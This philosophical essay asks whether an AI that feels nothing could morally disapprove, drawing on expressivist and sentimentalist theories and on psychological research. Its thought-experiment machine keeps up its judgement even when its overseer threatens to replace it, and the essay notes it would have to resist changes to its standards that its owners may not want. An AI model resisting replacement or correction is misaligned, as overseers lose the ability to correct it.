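Miller objects that someone could have attitudes like these and we could still sensibly ask whether she was moralising. For example, a listener might hate Wagner's music on aesthetic grounds. She is glad she hates it and resists any attempt to change her mind, so she wants to preserve her dislike. She also has the attitudes higher up Blackburn's ladder, because she despises people who enjoy Wagner and people who tolerate them. This makes her a snob, but she need not think anyone has done anything wrong.

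Blackburn might require the person who disapproves to demand that others share her particular kind of disapproval. When I think that murder is wrong, I won't be satisfied if you merely find it ugly. But to exclude that response, he would have to say that I want you to disapprove of murder morally, and moral disapproval is what he was trying to define.

Kauppinen traces the problem to the authority of moral judgements. We think that moral demands apply to people whatever they want, and that these demands sometimes exclude other considerations from a decision. The listener's contempt for Wagner need not have this authority, even for her.

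Allan Gibbard's definition is more specific. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, to think that stealing is wrong is to think it rational to feel guilty for stealing and to resent others for it, unless they have an excuse. To think a feeling rational is to accept norms that permit it. Gibbard treats accepting a norm as a tendency to act or feel in certain ways, which we are prepared to avow in discussion, rather than as a belief. The Wagner listener probably doesn't meet this definition, because she doesn't think that people in the next row should feel guilty.

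Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson offer a case in which it may make sense to feel guilty about an act that isn't wrong. Suppose you dismiss your foreign housekeeper because his presence makes your children unhappy. They write that it makes sense to feel guilty, and doubly so for having pandered to the children's naïve bigotry. Kauppinen points out that you might still think dismissing him was right, all things considered.

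Many readers will think the dismissal was wrong, so the case is not decisive. Kauppinen's own example avoids this difficulty. He imagines that Bill Clinton, after the Lewinsky scandal, accepts that he should feel guilty because it would help him show sincere contrition and mend things with his family. But in this example, Clinton privately remains convinced that the affair was harmless.

An expressivist can reply that Clinton has the wrong kind of reason for guilt. The relevant norms concern whether an act warrants guilt, not whether feeling guilty would do any good. This seems right, but the expressivist then has to explain what it is for an act to warrant guilt without saying the act is wrong.

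Gibbard's definition may also be too narrow. Björnsson and McPherson's *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* develops a case from David Merli in which an alien society has a word much like our "wrong". The aliens apply the word to similar acts and argue about similar borderline cases, but they respond to offenders with contempt where we would feel resentment, and offenders feel shame where we would feel guilt. We would probably translate their word as "wrong" and think we could disagree with them about morality. Yet if we loosen the definition enough to include the aliens, it may include the Wagner listener again.

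Björnsson and McPherson respond by giving up the search for a single essential attitude. They propose that typical judgements of wrongness have five features:

- The judge prefers that the act not take place.
- She accepts the judgement, and does not merely have a feeling that something is off.
- She is disposed to argue with people who reject it.
- Her grounds are that someone intentionally harmed others or put them at risk, or crossed a boundary that helps to sustain cooperation.
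- She is disposed to what they call social hostility, which ranges from withholding small kindnesses to ostracism and violence.

They suggest that these features tend to occur together because together they protect cooperation. Hostility deters cheats, for example, but showing it alone is risky, so it helps to press others to join in. The Wagner listener lacks some of these features. She objects to how the music sounds, and such a dislike typically affects which concerts a person goes to.

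The aliens lack guilt and resentment, but we still count them as moral judges. Björnsson and McPherson explain this by the purpose of moral talk, which is to bring people's attitudes into line. Treating others as making moral judgements serves that purpose if they are similar enough to us for moral argument to influence them. We become less sure as the cases get stranger. Philippa Foot imagined someone who thinks it good to clasp one's hands three times a day, whether or not any further good comes of it, and few of us would comfortably call that a moral view.

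This looks like the best expressivist reply, because it explains why we exclude the listener and include the aliens. But it depends on conjectures about human psychology, which Björnsson and McPherson acknowledge need empirical support.

### An attitude with the right history

Kauppinen adds a requirement about origin because he thinks role is not enough. On his view, which he calls historical sentimentalism, an attitude is moral only if it characteristically results from simulating how any informed and unbiased person would react in the position of those affected. This is a modern version of Smith's spectator.

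Kauppinen explains simulation with an example. Suppose I want to know whether a child would find *The Fellowship of the Ring* frightening. I imagine watching the orcs and adjust my emotional reactions to resemble the child's. I may then feel something like fear, which helps me decide not to show him the film but doesn't make me run away.

To judge John, I imagine being in Paul's situation, using the facts as I understand them rather than any false beliefs Paul has about John's motives. I also correct for my own tastes, friendships and moods. I may still feel angry, since even an unbiased person would get angry about some things. If my corrected reaction is something like anger at John, I become indignant with him myself. When no victim's reactions can guide us, as may happen with cruelty to animals, Kauppinen says we imagine the reactions of an onlooker or a trustee.

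He starts from anger rather than resentment because we can be angry with people without thinking they have done wrong. He is trying to avoid the circularity that threatened Smith, but he may not entirely succeed. The imagined anger has to arise when Paul has carried the television upstairs, but not when Paul is only a slight acquaintance asking for a favour. A critic could suspect that anger this selective already includes a thought about what John owes Paul.

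The Wagner listener's dislike isn't moral disapproval, because it doesn't come from imagining anyone's anger. If she objected to an orchestra playing Wagner to Holocaust survivors because she had put herself in their place, her objection would be moral disapproval. Kauppinen accepts that we can morally disapprove of a work of art in this way.

To show that role isn't enough, Kauppinen imagines Bob, who is outraged at the rain and at anyone who beats him at bingo or outbids him at an auction. Bob calls the people who beat him depraved, expects everyone to agree, and disapproves of those who don't feel guilty for winning. By stipulation, his state feels just like moral disapproval and plays the same role, but he never considers anyone else's point of view. Kauppinen concludes that Bob is at best mimicking moral judgement.

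Bob's state, though, probably could not play the same role. If we tell an ordinary person that she is angry only because she lost, she will usually feel some pressure to reconsider, but Bob will not. This is a difference in their dispositions, so we could exclude Bob without asking about his past.

Björnsson and McPherson also have a counterexample to Kauppinen. They imagine a society whose members identify with everyone involved in a case and weigh their preferences, without simulating their emotions. Once they reach a verdict, they are disposed to anger and guilt much as we are. It seems we could disagree with them about right and wrong, even though their verdicts have a different origin from ours. Schwitzgebel likewise holds that if an entity has the right dispositions, its causal history doesn't matter to what it believes.

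### Hot and cold judgements

People often condemn others without imagining themselves in anyone else's place. Some of these judgements are "hot", meaning they come directly from a gut reaction. Kauppinen's example is Jane, who sees a politician mocked on television and immediately decides that he is evil. Her judgement still counts as moral because she does put herself in other people's place when it matters. If someone challenges her snap judgements, she accepts that she ought to examine them.

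Kauppinen therefore holds that hot judgements depend on the full process. A person could in principle reach all her moral judgements by simulation, but not all of them by gut reactions like Bob's.

Cold judgements come from applying a rule. We can condemn an embezzler without picturing the people he robbed. Kauppinen follows Hume and Smith in treating such rules as generalisations from earlier verdicts that involved sentiment. The rules save effort and help keep self-interest in check.

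One person's judgements can also depend on other people's. Kauppinen compares some autistic people, who he thinks cannot simulate the reactions of others, to colour-blind people who rely on those with normal vision to tell them what colour things are. This is a questionable picture of autism, and he makes an exception for the animal scientist Temple Grandin, but the idea of borrowed judgement doesn't depend on the example. In his final formulation, an attitude can be moral if it belongs to a type that we can explain by the fact that the person sometimes goes through the full process, or emulates others who sometimes do.

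### Testing a machine

Imagine a machine that feels nothing and arranges favours among the residents of an apartment building. When it learns that John refused Paul a favour, it enters a lasting internal state that leads it to tell John he treated Paul badly and to give his next request a lower priority. It keeps this up even when John, who chairs the residents' committee, threatens to replace it. It argues with residents who see nothing wrong with the refusal, but it withdraws its criticism if it learns that John was ill. It learned to do all this from a very large number of human judgements.

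The machine obviously lacks Ayer's special feeling. But many human judgements seem to lack it too, so this tells us little.

Judging the machine by role gives a more mixed result. It does well on Ryle's approach and on a functionalist one. For Schwitzgebel, it has disapproval* and is at best an in-between case of disapproval. Prinz's definition excludes it if emotions have to be felt. To satisfy Blackburn, it would have to resist changes to its own standards, and its owners may not want it to.

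Gibbard's definition could either include or exclude the machine. The machine might accept a norm on which John should feel guilty and Paul may resent him, even though it can't feel guilt or resentment itself, just as people accept rules for situations they will never be in. In his later work, however, Gibbard treats these judgements as plans. Björnsson and McPherson describe the thought that John acted wrongly as a plan to resent him and to feel guilty if one were John, and the machine could not carry out either part.

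Björnsson and McPherson's theory seems to support counting the machine as a moral judge. Moral argument influences the machine, so we should expect people to treat it as making moral judgements. It also has milder forms of social hostility, such as putting John's requests lower on the list. Still, treating the machine as a moral judge might be useful even if it wasn't one.

Whether the machine's disapproval has the right origin depends on how the machine reaches its verdicts and on what it learned from human judgements.

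### Simulating anger without feeling it

Suppose the machine judges John by working out how an impartial person would react in Paul's place. It might simply predict that such a person would be angry, the way a forecaster predicts rain. That prediction is a belief about people, and Kauppinen says explicitly that moral disapproval is not a belief of this kind.

Alternatively, the machine might have reactions of its own, apply them to Paul's situation, and let the result shape its attitude to John. This is closer to what Kauppinen means, because he holds that we simulate other people's anger with the same system that makes us angry ourselves.

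Someone could extend Kauppinen's theory to machines by allowing quasi-emotions to be unfelt, although he does not propose this. He says that a quasi-emotion resembles a real emotion in how it feels and in its bodily effects, but does not motivate us in the same way. Taken literally, this excludes the machine. But he treats the system that produces quasi-emotions as a black box, and his theory depends on its output turning a view of Paul's situation into an attitude to John. An unfelt state might be able to do that. Kauppinen also denies that moral disapproval needs a particular feel to distinguish it from other kinds of disapproval.

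A harder problem is that we have to be able to get angry on our own behalf before we can use that ability on Paul's behalf. A machine that never reacts to how others treat it has no such ability to use. A designer could, for instance, give it a state that arises when someone breaks an agreement with it and makes it less cooperative towards that person. We would then have to decide whether this state was enough like anger.

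Prinz argues in *Against Empathy* that empathy is neither a component nor a necessary cause of moral judgement, so perhaps moral judgement doesn't need simulation at all. Kauppinen can accept much of this, since he thinks that taking on another person's actual emotion plays only a minor part in the process. Prinz's position doesn't help the machine much, though, because he thinks that moral judgements involve emotions such as anger, disgust and guilt. The machine would not have to simulate Paul's anger, but it would need emotions of its own.

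### Learning disapproval from people

Emulation may be an easier route for the machine. It learned from the judgements of people, many of whom sometimes put themselves in others' place. If the machine is emulating those people, its disapproval could have the right origin even though it never simulates anyone. Kauppinen believes the right role and the right origin together are enough for moral judgement. If so, an unfeeling machine that had both would morally disapprove of John.

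To count as moral disapproval, something would need the right role as well as the right origin. A recording of Paul's friends condemning John has the right origin, because the friends put themselves in Paul's place, but it doesn't disapprove of anything.

It is also unclear whether learning from people's judgements amounts to emulating the people. A colour-blind man who relies on his friends' eyesight treats them as authorities and accepts their corrections, whereas a machine that merely reproduces patterns in human verdicts will copy Bob's verdicts as readily as Jane's. Kauppinen requires a moral judge to recognise in practice that gut reactions are not enough, for example by looking for more information or reconsidering when someone says she has ignored another person's perspective. The machine could have dispositions like these. Its disposition to drop the complaint when it learns that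 John was ill is a small example.

Kauppinen might not be persuaded, since he denies that even small children make fully moral judgements. At three and a half, children already judge that it is wrong to throw sand in another child's face, whatever an authority figure says, and when asked why, they say things like "it hurts". But Kauppinen notes that children don't seem to feel guilt until perhaps the age of seven, and that small children don't consider people's intentions when they think about punishment. The machine could learn to consider intentions, but it could never feel guilt.

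Kauppinen is equally strict about a person who has no sympathy for anyone and works out by reasoning alone that breaking promises is wrong. He suggests that either she is secretly drawing on sentiments, or she has missed the point of morality and is not making a moral judgement. A Kantian would reject this, and Kauppinen does not claim to settle the dispute. But if he is right, a machine that derived its principles by pure reasoning would have less claim to moral disapproval than one that learned them from us.

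## What human evidence shows about feeling and moral judgement

Kauppinen's claim about the person with no sympathy is partly psychological. Researchers can study the moral judgements of people who feel less than most of us do, or they can change what people feel and see whether their judgements change too. The implications for machines depend on which role we think feeling plays in moral judgement, and there are at least four possibilities.

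| Role of feeling | What we would expect in humans | Does it exclude a machine that feels nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of the judgement | Nobody judges without it | Yes |
| It causes the judgement | Changing the feeling changes the verdict | No, unless nothing else could cause the same judgement |
| We need it to learn how to judge | People who never had it judge abnormally, but people who lose it later may not | Only if machines have to learn the way children do |
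| It merely accompanies the judgement | Changing the feeling makes no difference to the verdict | No |

Feeling might both teach us to make moral judgements when we are small and cause many of the judgements we make later. Only the view that feeling is part of moral judgement itself, which I'll call constitution, rules out moral judgement outright in a machine without feelings. Prinz is the best-known defender of this view.

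The claim that emotions constitute moral judgements is also the hardest to test. Prinz says that every brain-imaging study he knows of found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people made moral judgements. But he accepts that the emotions might only accompany the judgements. A smoker who has worked out that cigarettes are dangerous may feel anxious when she sees one, but the anxiety is not how she reached that conclusion. The decisive experiment would remove all of a person's emotions while leaving the rest of the mind working, and Prinz acknowledges that no known clinical condition does this.

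### Frank and the marijuana

Prinz also ran an unpublished survey about Frank, whose fraternity brothers sometimes smoke marijuana. Frank insists that this is morally unacceptable, but he feels no anger or disgust when he sees them do it. One day, when they are out, he smokes some himself and feels no shame. Prinz asked twenty participants whether Frank really thinks smoking marijuana is wrong, and 89.5% chose the answer that he really thinks it is acceptable.

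A separate group read about Fred, who says that smoking is fine but feels disgusted by it and ashamed after trying it. In this group, 68.4% said that Fred really thinks smoking is wrong.

A survey like this can show how people decide what someone else thinks. This matters because "she thinks it's wrong" is an everyday phrase, and its meaning depends partly on how ordinary speakers use it. But the survey can't establish what the thought consists of. Participants may treat a person's feelings as evidence of her moral judgement without believing that the judgement is made of feelings, just as we treat smoke as evidence of fire. Prinz lists this among the survey's limitations and adds that participants may simply distrust what people say about themselves.

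A further problem is that Frank smokes, so he lacks both the feelings that usually go with disapproval and the disposition to avoid what he condemns. Someone who thought disapproval was entirely a matter of conduct could therefore give the same answer as the 89.5%. A better test would describe a Frank who feels nothing but never smokes, argues with his brothers about smoking and turns down invitations to join them.

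### Disgust in the laboratory

If feelings cause moral judgements, inducing a feeling unrelated to the case might change the verdict. Psychologists have mostly tested this with disgust, which people can feel without thinking anyone has done wrong, as when they see a rotting carcass. Anger is harder to interpret. People usually get angry because they think someone has behaved badly, so a link between anger and condemnation might only reflect that thought.

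In the earliest published experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read a harmless word such as "often". The participants then judged misdeeds more harshly if the description contained that word. Other researchers induced disgust with fart spray, a filthy desk, and the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, collected 51 published and unpublished studies with 5,102 participants, and 50 of the studies tested whether disgust makes condemnation harsher. On average, disgust made verdicts harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in verdicts. The average effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for studies that were probably never published, the effect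 disappeared (−0.01).

Even the estimate of 0.11 may be too high, because a participant seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter and so may already disapprove of someone before reading the first story. But disgusting tastes and smells had a larger effect than disgusting pictures. In 13 studies, disgust also made people slightly harsher in judging acts that were not moral offences.

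In 2011, Prinz and two colleagues reported that a bitter drink made people's moral judgements harsher, in an experiment with 57 participants. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants. The combined effects were smaller than the original ones and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one analysis, participants given the bitter drink did judge more harshly than those given a neutral drink, but not more harshly than those given a sweet one.

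People who are easily disgusted tend to be stricter in their moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 in data from 72,443 people. But this doesn't show which comes first. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may pay more attention to things like dog mess on the pavement, and so feel disgusted more often.

This evidence counts against the idea that disgust from an unrelated source has much influence on moral judgement, but less against the idea that our feelings about the act itself do. Being angry with John over how he treated Paul is very different from having just drunk something bitter. Landy and Goodwin accept that emotions nobody measured could be the main influence on moral judgement.

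Edward Royzman and colleagues came closer to testing this, because they asked about feelings towards the act. In one study, described by Landy and Goodwin, participants read about people who could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than their disgust or sympathy did. This counts against the view that the strongest feeling determines the verdict, but less so against the view that every moral judgement involves some feeling, however weak.

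### Psychopaths and the teacher's permission

Psychopathy is a personality disorder associated with callousness, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. If psychopaths feel little for other people and also can't make moral judgements, that would be some evidence that moral judgement requires feeling.

The usual test is the moral/conventional task, which psychologists first used with children. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that children as young as three agree that a teacher can make it acceptable to talk in class, but not to hit someone or pull hair. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, suggests that having moral concepts plausibly requires at least the ability to tell moral norms from conventional ones, so the task may also set a minimum for machines.

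In 1995, James Blair used eight stories set in schools to test whether ten psychopaths and ten other offenders distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. As Fu (2023) recounts in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, Blair expected the psychopaths to treat hitting like talking in class, as something a teacher could permit. Instead, they treated talking in class like hitting, as wrong whatever the teacher said. They were also less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

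Blair suggested that the psychopaths couldn't tell moral rules from conventional ones and were trying to hide it. He thinks children learn what is bad through negative emotions, and that psychopaths don't. This is a version of the learning hypothesis. But an offender who wanted to seem reformed might condemn everything even if he knew the difference.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, told 109 offenders that members of society had rated exactly half of the acts on a list as morally wrong, and asked them to pick out that half. This removed the temptation to condemn everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, but some components of the score did, as did IQ.

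Fu concludes that psychopaths have moral concepts and make moral judgements but don't care about them. I think this goes further than the evidence, because the offenders had to say what other people consider wrong, and one can do that without disapproving of anything. An atheist, for example, may know which foods a religion forbids. A machine that had only learned to predict survey answers could also do well on this version of the task.

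*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

People with more psychopathic traits differ only slightly from others in moral judgement, at least on the tests researchers use most. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Unusual decisions here meant a greater readiness to sacrifice the one person, which many philosophers would defend.

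It isn't clear that psychopaths lack the relevant feelings. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people assessed with the standard psychopathy checklists. About 89% of the 1,672 results were not statistically significant, according to the summary in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*. Counting results this way is crude, since a small study can easily miss a real difference, but the studies with more statistical power had a higher share of null results.

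If psychopaths have roughly normal feelings for others, we can learn nothing from their roughly normal judgements about beings that have no feelings. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, had earlier proposed as a compromise that psychopaths have weaker emotions rather than none, and so still make moral judgements, but slightly different ones. That fits Marshall and colleagues' numbers and would suit a sentimentalist. But a rationalist could accept the same numbers and say that a slight difference in judgement is to be expected if feeling has only a minor influence.

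### The comparison with autism

Philosophers have also compared psychopaths with autistic people. Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that both groups have trouble with empathy, yet many autistic people are highly conscientious and care about doing what they have reason to do. So psychopaths' moral failings can't simply be due to a lack of empathy. She thought psychopaths lacked this concern for reasons, which favours Kant over Hume.

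Elisa Aaltola drew almost the opposite conclusion in *Affective Empathy as Core Moral Agency* (2014). She distinguished working out what someone feels from sharing the feeling. Psychopaths may be good at working out other people's feelings without sharing them, while autistic people may share feelings they find hard to work out. If so, the comparison suggests that sharing feelings is central to moral agency.

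Blair tested 20 autistic children, half of whom had failed a false-belief task. In the best-known version of this task, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. In the original experiment, 16 of 20 autistic children failed to choose the basket. In Blair's study, even the children who had failed such a task could tell moral rules from conventional ones, and did as well as the comparison groups. So this ability doesn't seem to depend on being good at working out what other people believe.

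On Aaltola's view, a machine that feels nothing would probably not be a moral agent. Kennett's view seems to leave more room for such a machine, but her argument concerns empathy, not feeling in general. An autistic person who finds other people hard to read may still feel guilty or be furious about unfairness, so the comparison can't show that someone who felt nothing at all could make moral judgements. Aaltola and Kennett also both assume that psychopaths are deficient in some kind of empathy, which the review of 66 studies calls into question.

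### Nichols's sentimental rules

Shaun Nichols used Blair's findings to build a theory that gives feeling a more limited role. In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), he argued that the core cases of moral judgement depend on both a body of rules against harming people and an emotional response to other people's suffering, which needs only a minimal ability to understand other minds. The response alone is not enough, since a landslide can upset us although no rule has been broken. We treat a rule as more than a convention when it forbids something that would upset us anyway. A rule about which fork to use remains a convention because nobody suffers when a guest breaks it.

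Nichols thought that autistic children have both mechanisms and that psychopaths lack the emotional response. He held that a child needs both mechanisms to develop a sense of non-conventional wrongs, so his theory is partly about learning and doesn't require us to feel something every time we judge. He argued, against other sentimentalists, that people also make moral judgements when they are not feeling emotional.

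A machine could presumably store rules against harm. Whether it could have the emotional response depends on what that response is, and Fu complains that Nichols never makes this clear. Nichols describes it as fast and involuntary, but working out that 1 + 1 = 2 is too, and we don't call that an emotion.

Fu, a philosopher who argues that we have no special faculty for morality, also offers counterexamples. One comes from the 2018 Champions League final, in which Sergio Ramos of Real Madrid brought down Liverpool's Mohamed Salah and put him out of the match. Fu, a Liverpool supporter, was angry with Ramos and distressed by the injury, but thinks it would have been irrational to insist that Ramos had done something morally wrong. So the rule and the feeling can both be present without a moral judgement. Nichols could reply that footballers accept some risk of injury, so the ordinary rule against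 harm doesn't apply. (Plenty of Liverpool supporters would reply that it was morally wrong.)

Fu's argument about praise is stronger. In an experiment, Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. Most people blame him if the programme does harm, but most think he deserves no praise if it helps. Both are moral evaluations, but the second involves no suffering and no rule against harm. This suggests that Nichols's theory is incomplete, though it may still be right about harm.

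Fu argues against Prinz with the case of a mother hiding from enemy soldiers with other villagers. Her baby is crying, and unless she smothers it, the soldiers will find and kill everyone. She might decide that smothering the baby is right and feel only agony as she does it. If approval is a positive feeling, it is hard to see where hers is. Prinz could say that she makes two judgements, that killing the baby is terrible and that saving the others is good, and that the first overwhelms the second.

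Fu cites an experiment in which infants of six and ten months preferred a cartoon shape that had helped another shape over one that had hindered it. Fu takes this as a sign that children have moral values before their parents have trained their emotions. But liking the helpful shape could itself be a feeling, so the experiment is poor evidence of judgement without feeling.

Fu's case shows that Prinz and Nichols claimed more than their evidence supports. It doesn't show that a being with no feelings could make moral judgements, because none of the people in these studies lacked feelings entirely. Fu also argues that machines can engage in moral cognition, but bases this on the performance of large language models.

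### Condemning without reasons, in people and in language models

Haidt and colleagues asked people about acts that seem to harm nobody. In one story, someone cooks and eats discarded human flesh that had been donated for research. People generally said this was wrong but couldn't give convincing reasons. Many admitted it, and Larsen reports that a typical comment was that they knew it was wrong but couldn't come up with a reason. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

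People sometimes hold to a moral verdict even when they can't give reasons for it. Haidt took this as evidence that intuitions, including emotions, produce our verdicts and that we look for reasons afterwards. Prinz's theory predicts something similar. But a verdict without reasons need not come from a feeling. Native English speakers, for example, know that "a red big car" sounds wrong, though most can't say why.

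Royzman and colleagues questioned whether people are dumbfounded at all in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). The title refers to Haidt's best-known story, in which a brother and sister have sex once, in secret and with contraception, and come to no harm. They found that many participants didn't believe the siblings were unharmed. Someone who thinks the siblings could easily have been hurt has a good reason to object, even if the interviewer refuses to accept it. Once the researchers accounted for such beliefs, the rate of dumbfounding was indistinguishable from zero.

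*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* (2025) describes a similar test on three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. The models judged harmless taboo acts much as people did, but slightly more leniently. Their ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted how wrong they called it, while their ratings of harm did not. The study treats the bothersomeness ratings as the counterpart of an emotional reaction.

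If these models feel nothing, then something without feelings can produce the pattern that Haidt found in people, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of feeling. But the models learned from text by people who do have feelings, and those feelings may have caused the verdicts that the models learned to reproduce. The models' output therefore doesn't show that the pattern could have arisen if no one had feelings.

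Defenders of constitution can reply that the models are not making moral judgements at all, and the similarity between the models' verdicts and ours can't settle whether they are. But it counts against the learning hypothesis, because it suggests that a system can learn much of our pattern of condemnation from other people's words, without having had the feelings.

The study also tested whether GPT-5 would act on its verdicts. The model consistently condemned the acts but often complied when someone directly asked for help with them. It always refused in a comparison case where the person's intentions were openly malicious.

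Frank condemned marijuana and then smoked it, and Prinz's participants decided that he didn't really think it was wrong. They might say the same about GPT-5 and the dog. That judgement could be too quick, since people sometimes help with things they disapprove of, as a vegetarian waiter does when serving a steak. Still, if disapproval is a matter of dispositions, GPT-5's refusals in the malicious case are better evidence of disapproval than anything it wrote about eating pets.

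## Can an agent that feels nothing understand wrongness?

Nobody has studied a person with no feelings at all, so philosophers have had to imagine one. Their usual candidate is the zombie, a physical duplicate of a human being that has no felt experience. It complains about the weather and cries at sad films, but nothing hurts or pleases it. Philosophers first used zombies to argue that if such a creature is possible, there must be more facts about us than the physical ones.

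Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. A moral zombie would give to charity, stand up for vulnerable people, and insult and betray others, but never feel guilt, compassion or pain. Véliz accepts that we can imagine this creature and that it could do a lot of good or harm, but a hurricane can also do harm without being a moral agent. She doubts that we can coherently imagine the zombie acting for moral reasons and being accountable for what it does. She thinks algorithms are in the same position, since they already do some of what human decision-makers do but feel nothing.

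Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. A moral agent must understand what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
2. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand this.
3. A moral agent must also act for moral reasons, and so must value things.
4. Only a being that feels can value anything.
5. So a being that feels nothing is not a moral agent, and we cannot hold it accountable.

Moral agency involves more than moral judgement, but the first two steps bear directly on judgement. A being that can't understand what is bad about hurting people can hardly judge that hurting them is wrong.

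Semler defends the opposite view with a different thought experiment, in which computer scientists recruit philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability except consciousness. She argues that they could succeed, at least in principle.

### Having felt pain

Véliz thinks a moral agent needs some sense of what pain and pleasure are like. When we consider doing something that would injure a person, we remember what an injury feels like, and we may flinch at the thought. The agent doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour and want to help her.

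Semler replies that we have two concepts of pain: a first-personal one, which captures what pain is like from the inside, and a third-personal one, which we use to think about pain in other people. An agent with only the third-personal concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. She adds that nobody grasps every aspect of any concept, so missing one aspect of pain need not prevent the agent from knowing them.

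She also thinks moral understanding depends less on our own experience than Véliz supposes. We understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters morally that another person is one. Having felt something similar doesn't guarantee understanding either, since someone who has only been sad may not understand a friend's depression.

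These examples suggest that we can understand suffering we have never experienced, and that having had a similar experience may not be enough to understand it. But everyone in the examples has felt something, and Véliz claims only that some experience of pain or pleasure is necessary, so she can accept both points. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes her claim partly speculative. She asks her opponents to explain what a small amount of felt pain would add.

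Feeling may let us see why pain is bad. Suppose Paul hurts his back because he had to move house without John's help. An unfeeling machine could trace the pain to a strained muscle, predict that Paul will sleep badly, and say that his pain is bad. If we kept asking why, it would eventually say that pain hurts, as a person would, but it would be relying on the word of people who have been in pain. That may not matter for telling right from wrong, since we often rely on doctors to tell us that a painless lump is dangerous. It matters more if understanding means seeing for oneself why something is bad.

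### The blind woman with a colour detector

Raffaele Rodogno made a more explicitly sentimentalist argument in *Robots and the Limits of Morality* (2016), which Semler discusses in detail. Rodogno argued that we can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly only if we have mastered judging when certain emotions are appropriate, which requires having such emotions ourselves.

Rodogno imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light coming from whatever she touches. She can work out that tomatoes and fire engines are the same colour and make most of the inferences sighted people make about colours. But Rodogno thinks she can't grasp why one colour is calming and another cheerful, because those connections depend on how the colours look. Similarly, an agent without moral emotions could sort actions into right and wrong and still miss part of what wrongness is.

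Semler objects that this standard for having a concept is too high. The blind woman may be unable to make some inferences about red, but it doesn't follow that she lacks the concept. Semler compares her to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but Semler says they assume she already had the concept of red.

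Semler also thinks the blind woman could learn the missing connections. Other people could tell her that blue is calming, and she could study what happens in their brains. She might even guess that red suggests anger, because blood and fire are red.

Rodogno also held that we need emotions to acquire the concept of wrongness. Semler answers that a machine might acquire it from examples or definitions instead. Some language models condemn much the same acts as people do, which is some evidence for her answer if using the concept correctly is enough for having it.

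Semler's replies work best for an individual living among people who have feelings. Sighted people had to decide which frequencies the blind woman should call red. If nobody had ever seen anything, her device would still measure light, but she would have no reason to divide the spectrum where we do. If wrongness is like red, a machine could have the concept without feelings, but only because other beings have them, which a sentimentalist could easily accept.

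Semler doubts that wrongness is like red, which we must experience to understand. She points out that we can understand equality and democracy without any particular feeling, and she sees no reason to treat moral concepts differently. So her disagreement with Rodogno is partly the old one about whether morality is more like maths or beauty.

### Responding to reasons without feeling their pull

Véliz imagines a robot that sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. She says that the woman's struggle is an instruction for the robot rather than a reason. The robot does not know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve hers. A machine's "values" would be items on a list with numerical weights, and in her words "entities that do not feel cannot value".

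Véliz also wrote in 2021 that we can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it. That is harder to defend now that language models often change their answers in response to an argument. But her main point doesn't depend on it, because a moral zombie would be exactly as open to persuasion as we are. If it steps on someone's foot and moves when the person says it hurts, Véliz still questions whether it is responding to that reason, given that it has never felt pain.

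Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. The first is noticing what matters morally. If Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody, he has to notice the bystander. The second is counting the injury as a reason against the short route. The third is controlling his decisions, so that he would choose differently if the reasons were different. For example, someone dividing money between two people should reconsider if she learns that one has robbed the other.

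None of these abilities obviously requires felt experience. We can learn over the telephone that someone is in pain, and weigh that fact coolly. Véliz thinks an agent can respond to a reason only if it feels the reason's pull. Semler accepts that people often feel such a pull, but we also feel the pull of fear and self-interest, and sometimes we have to act against the stronger feeling. If we found out that a woman had felt nothing while making a long series of sensible moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been ignoring the reasons.

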